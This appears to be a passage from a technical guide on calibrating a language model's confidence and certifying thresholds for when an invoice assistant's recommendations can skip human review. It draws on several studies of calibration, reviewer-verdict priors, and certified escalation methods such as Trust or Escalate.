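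The invoices in the 70–84 percent band have the same weakness. Those from retailers and those from construction firms both have a stated confidence of 78 percent, but their agreement rates are 90 and 62 percent. Correcting 78 to 76 lowers the band's Brier score by 0.0004. Giving each customer type its own figure lowers it by a further 0.0196, but a rule that uses only the stated confidence can't do this, because that confidence is the same for both types.

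Dey and colleagues measured this loss in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They trained predictors of correctness on more information, including the models' activations, and converted each predictor into a rule that uses only the original confidence. On yes-or-no reading questions, the conversion raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. An operator that can compute such a predictor for every case should therefore use it directly instead of converting it.

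Where this is too expensive, the predictor can still help when the cases have changed and no new verdicts exist. The operator runs it once on a batch of new, unreviewed cases and fits isotonic regression to its predictions as if they were verdicts. Across six changes of difficulty, task or subject, this reduced the squared error by 4.9 to 16.4 percent compared with isotonic regression on the old labelled cases. The predictor's mistakes do no harm if they cancel out at each confidence level. But if its predictions are 8 points too high throughout, the corrected confidence will also be 8 points too high, no matter how many cases the operator adds.

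### Testing a correction on fresh reviews

Band replacement gives a calibration gap of exactly zero on the reviews used to fit it, even if every rate in the table was due to chance, so the operator cannot use those reviews to test whether a correction works. The operator should finalize the rule, collect new random reviews, and compare the squared error of the corrected and original confidences on them.

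Dey and colleagues make this comparison with a version of the gambler's test, betting on each fresh case that the correction has the smaller squared error. If the operator is comparing three corrections and accepts a 5 percent risk of adopting a useless one, it adopts a correction only if the bets on it turn $1 into at least $60, or 3/0.05. In 47,400 replays of stored data, a helpful correction passed this test 43 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a more conservative test. No correction that did worse on the held-out questions passed this test.

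Small corrections take many reviews to confirm. In the invoice assistant's top band, lowering the stated confidence from 97 percent to 93 reduces the squared error only if the true agreement rate is below 95, halfway between them. If the true rate is 93, confirming that it is below 95 takes about 1,000 fresh reviews, by the sample-size formula used earlier. A company that cannot collect that many should prefer a simple correction and at least check that the new gaps are not clearly larger than the old ones.

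Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions. When Dey and colleagues set the cost of a review at a tenth of the cost of a wrong answer, the rule was to accept answers with at least 90 percent confidence. Before correction, one Qwen model's confidence reached this threshold on 73 percent of mathematics problems. After correction, it reached the threshold on none, because its highest value fell from 90.0015 to 89.9516 percent. In 23 of 24 comparisons, a threshold fitted directly to the original score led to lower average cost than one fitted to the corrected score. The models were small, and language models did some of the grading, but an operator that only needs a cut-off for review may do better to fit it to reviewed cases without correcting the confidence first.

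### Confidence from reviewers' own verdicts

The operator can also calculate a confidence from the reviews. If reviewers have reversed one in five recommendations of a certain kind, the operator can give the next such recommendation a confidence of 80 percent, whatever the assistant states. This is difficult for the many kinds of recommendation that have had only a handful of reviews.

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, address this by pooling sparse counts with a prior. Patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, go through several drug regimens, and researchers need to know which changes of regimen begin a new line of therapy. GPT-5-mini judged each change. The estimated chance that a clinician would reverse its judgement is

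(e + k × prior) / (n + k)

where n is the number of similar judgements that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they reversed, and k is 4. The prior therefore counts as much as four earlier reviews. With one reversal in five and a prior of 10 percent, the estimate is (1 + 0.4)/(5 + 4), or 15.6 percent instead of 20. With no reversals in five, it is 4.4 percent instead of zero. After ten reversals in 50, it is 19.3 percent, so the prior hardly matters any more.

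The prior chance of error comes from how clinicians usually decide such cases. If they judge 90 percent of a certain kind of change to be a new line, that chance is 10 percent when the model also calls the change a new line and 90 percent when it does not. An invoice company could do the same for each kind of invoice. If accountants refuse 90 percent of invoices that lack a purchase order, a recommendation to pay one should start with low confidence.

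The method ranks patients by multiplying the confidences of all the changes in each patient's history, and clinicians review the patients with the lowest products. Their verdicts then update the counts and go into the model's prompt as precedents. Oni and colleagues simulated this process on 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already judged in full. They measured how many patients clinicians had to review before at most 5 percent of all patients still had an uncorrected mistake.

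| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest self-reported confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence from clinicians' verdicts first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with mistakes | 29.8% |

The model's own confidence ranked patients poorly because it rated 96 percent of its judgements at 8 or more out of 10. Its ECE was 0.278, compared with 0.058 for the new method. The 0.278 overstates how badly the model rated single judgements, because the researchers also multiplied its ratings across each patient's history. Six ratings of 9 out of 10 multiply to 53 percent, but about 70 percent of patients had entirely correct histories without review.

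An operator could not stop at 44.6 percent, because it would not know that the remaining error had fallen to 5 percent. It would have to use the method's own estimate of that error, which typically reached 5 percent after clinicians had reviewed 56 percent of the patients. By then, the actual error was 2.1 percent. Waiting for the estimate is cautious, but it gives up much of the reduction in review work. With self-reported confidence, the estimate did not reach 5 percent until clinicians had reviewed 84 percent.

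The evidence is a simulation with one small model on one dataset, by employees of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The averages come from 100 groups of 100 patients drawn from the same 136, so the groups overlap heavily and the narrow intervals understate the uncertainty. The method also learns from reviews that put patients with unusual histories first, which may be why the model's low-confidence answers were correct more often than the method predicted. Random reviews would avoid this bias but find fewer mistakes. The formula is useful with either kind of review, for example in the 20 combinations of confidence band and customer type that had only 20 reviews each.

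### What the threshold should achieve

When a recommendation skips review, the company saves the cost of a review but risks the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the cheapest policy is to skip review when confidence is above

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If a review costs $3 and a wrong decision costs $60, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 95 percent. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, derives the same rule for court cases and notes that the threshold should differ between the two possible decisions if their errors have different costs. A wrongly refused invoice can usually be fixed with a phone call, but money paid on a wrongly approved one may never be recovered, so "pay" recommendations need a higher threshold.

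The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80 percent, a review is worth less, and the threshold in the example falls to about 94 percent. The formula also assumes that the confidence is calibrated. Under the Platt correction above, a stated confidence of about 98 percent corresponds to a true 95 percent for the invoice assistant, so a company that applied the threshold to the stated figures would let too many invoices skip review.

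### Trust or Escalate

An operator can avoid relying on calibration by testing thresholds against reviewed cases. One method is to choose the lowest threshold above which reviewers agreed with the system in, say, 90 percent of the sampled cases. If that threshold only just meets the target in the sample, it is about as likely to miss it in future as to meet it.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) replaces the observed disagreement rate with an upper bound, the highest true rate still compatible with the sample. It calculates this bound with the one-sided form of the exact method described earlier. The procedure starts at a high threshold, where errors should be rarest, and moves down while the bound stays within the target. The operator uses the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, the procedure needs no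 correction for the number of thresholds it tries.

The researchers tested this on language models that judge which of two summaries is better. Small models judged first, and their low-confidence cases went to larger models, ending with GPT-4-turbo. The target was 90 percent agreement with people. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 cases each time to set the confidence thresholds.

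| Way of setting the threshold | Runs that met the target | Share of cases judged |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, with several models | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Observed rate, GPT-4-turbo | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Observed rate, GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.0% | 9.4% |
| Observed rate, Mistral-7B | 54.7% | 5.6% |
| Confidence of 90% at face value, GPT-4-turbo | 42.0% | 89.6% |

The 90.8 percent success rate matches the design, which allowed a 10 percent chance of failure. The comparison with single models is not exact, because none of them used the upper bound alone. But GPT-4-turbo, using the observed rate, judged only two percentage points more of the cases and missed the target in more than half of the runs.

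The share of cases that a model can judge depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so Jung and colleagues also introduced Simulated Annotators. In this method, the model judges the new case several times, each time after seeing a few examples of a different person's choices. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer. For GPT-4-turbo on one set of chat responses, this reduced ECE from 0.215 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72, compared with verbalized confidence. Most of the improvement probably comes from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real people, because ECE was still only 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705 when the examples had random labels.

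### The bound on the invoices

In the invoice assistant's top confidence band, reviewers disagreed with 7 of 100 recommendations. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate is about 13 percent, so the company cannot conclude that reviewers agree with at least 90 percent of recommendations in this band. It could have concluded this if reviewers had disagreed with four or fewer. If the true agreement rate is 93 percent, the company needs roughly 560 reviews for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rate is at least 90 percent.

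The company may do better with a higher threshold. Suppose it wants at most 8 percent disagreement and reviews 300 random invoices from the band, where the assistant's stated confidence is always 95, 98 or 100 percent.

| Threshold | Reviewed | Disagreements | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 1 | 6.2% | Pass |
| 98% | 150 | 4 | 6.0% | Pass |
| 95% | 300 | 21 | about 10% | Fail |

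The company can let the 3,000 invoices at 98 percent and above skip review. If it had ignored the bound and relied on the observed disagreement rate, which is 7 percent at the 95 percent threshold, it would have let all 6,000 skip review.

Testing may stop at the first step if the highest threshold has too few cases above it to pass. With a limit of 8 percent, passing takes at least 36 reviews, even with a perfect record. The operator should therefore start at a threshold with more than 36 cases above it.

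### Later work on certified thresholds

Researchers call a threshold certified when a bound of this kind supports it. Saka certified thresholds for predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in each of 1,000 cases, with a target accuracy of 95 percent. The system decided 14 percent of cases automatically and was right in 96.8 percent of them. An uncertified version decided 29 percent and was right in 85.9 percent of those. The score came from word frequencies, not a language model.

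The certificate failed for the rarer result, no violation, which made up only a tenth of the cases. The error rate for these cases exceeded the limit in 46 percent of the random splits. Saka, who works at a legal-AI company, attributes this to the small number of such cases. An invoice company would have the same difficulty with "refuse" recommendations if it pays most invoices. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), the system escalates every case in a class if no threshold qualifies for that class.

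That method also chooses its candidate thresholds on one set of cases and certifies them on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that nobody should relax a threshold after seeing the errors in the final test. Otherwise the test is being used to choose the threshold, and its result will look too good.

The exact bound assumes cases are independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that judges whether AI agents completed their tasks. Many agents had attempted the same tasks, and attempts at one task tended to succeed or fail together. On one dataset with 32 tasks, the usual method certified that the model could judge 98 percent of attempts automatically with an error rate of at most 20 percent. When the researchers repeatedly redrew whole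 tasks at random, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5 percent of the draws, although the certificate allowed this in only 5 percent.

Gan and colleagues instead calculate the bound by redrawing whole groups of tasks. This certified between 30 and 84 percent of the work where a usable judge existed, while stricter methods for grouped data certified nothing. The 17.5 percent figure makes the usual method's failure look more certain than it is, because they could not reproduce the failure in simulations where they knew the true error rate. Redrawing whole groups is still a sensible precaution for an operator with many invoices from the same supplier. Gan and colleagues also note that recalibration cannot help a model qualify, because certification depends only on the order of the scores.

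### When a threshold expires

A certificate applies to cases like those in the sample. Suppose a new version of the invoice assistant makes the same recommendations but states 98 percent confidence on the 3,000 invoices where it used to state 95 percent. With the threshold at 98 percent, 6,000 invoices would then skip review instead of 3,000. Reviewers would have rejected 90 of the original 3,000, but they would reject 420 of the 6,000, so the disagreement rate would rise from 3 to 7 percent. A change in the invoices could have the same effect even if the assistant stayed the same.

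Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting thresholds on responses from some chat models and applying them to responses from others. The method still met its target in more than 90 percent of runs. The result is encouraging for modest changes, but the judges and the task stayed the same. The proof does not cover changes of any kind, so the operator has no guarantee after one.

Recalibration also invalidates a threshold, because the same number then selects different cases. The company should therefore certify the threshold again after every correction, model update or prompt change, and whenever a monitoring alarm suggests drift. The evidence can come only from the random audit of invoices above the threshold, because the other reviews cover only invoices below it. Reviews from before the change no longer count, so if the company audits 50 invoices a month at 98 percent confidence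 and above, it needs three months to replace the 150 reviews behind its threshold. Until then, it has to send more of these invoices to reviewers or accept an error rate that it has not measured.
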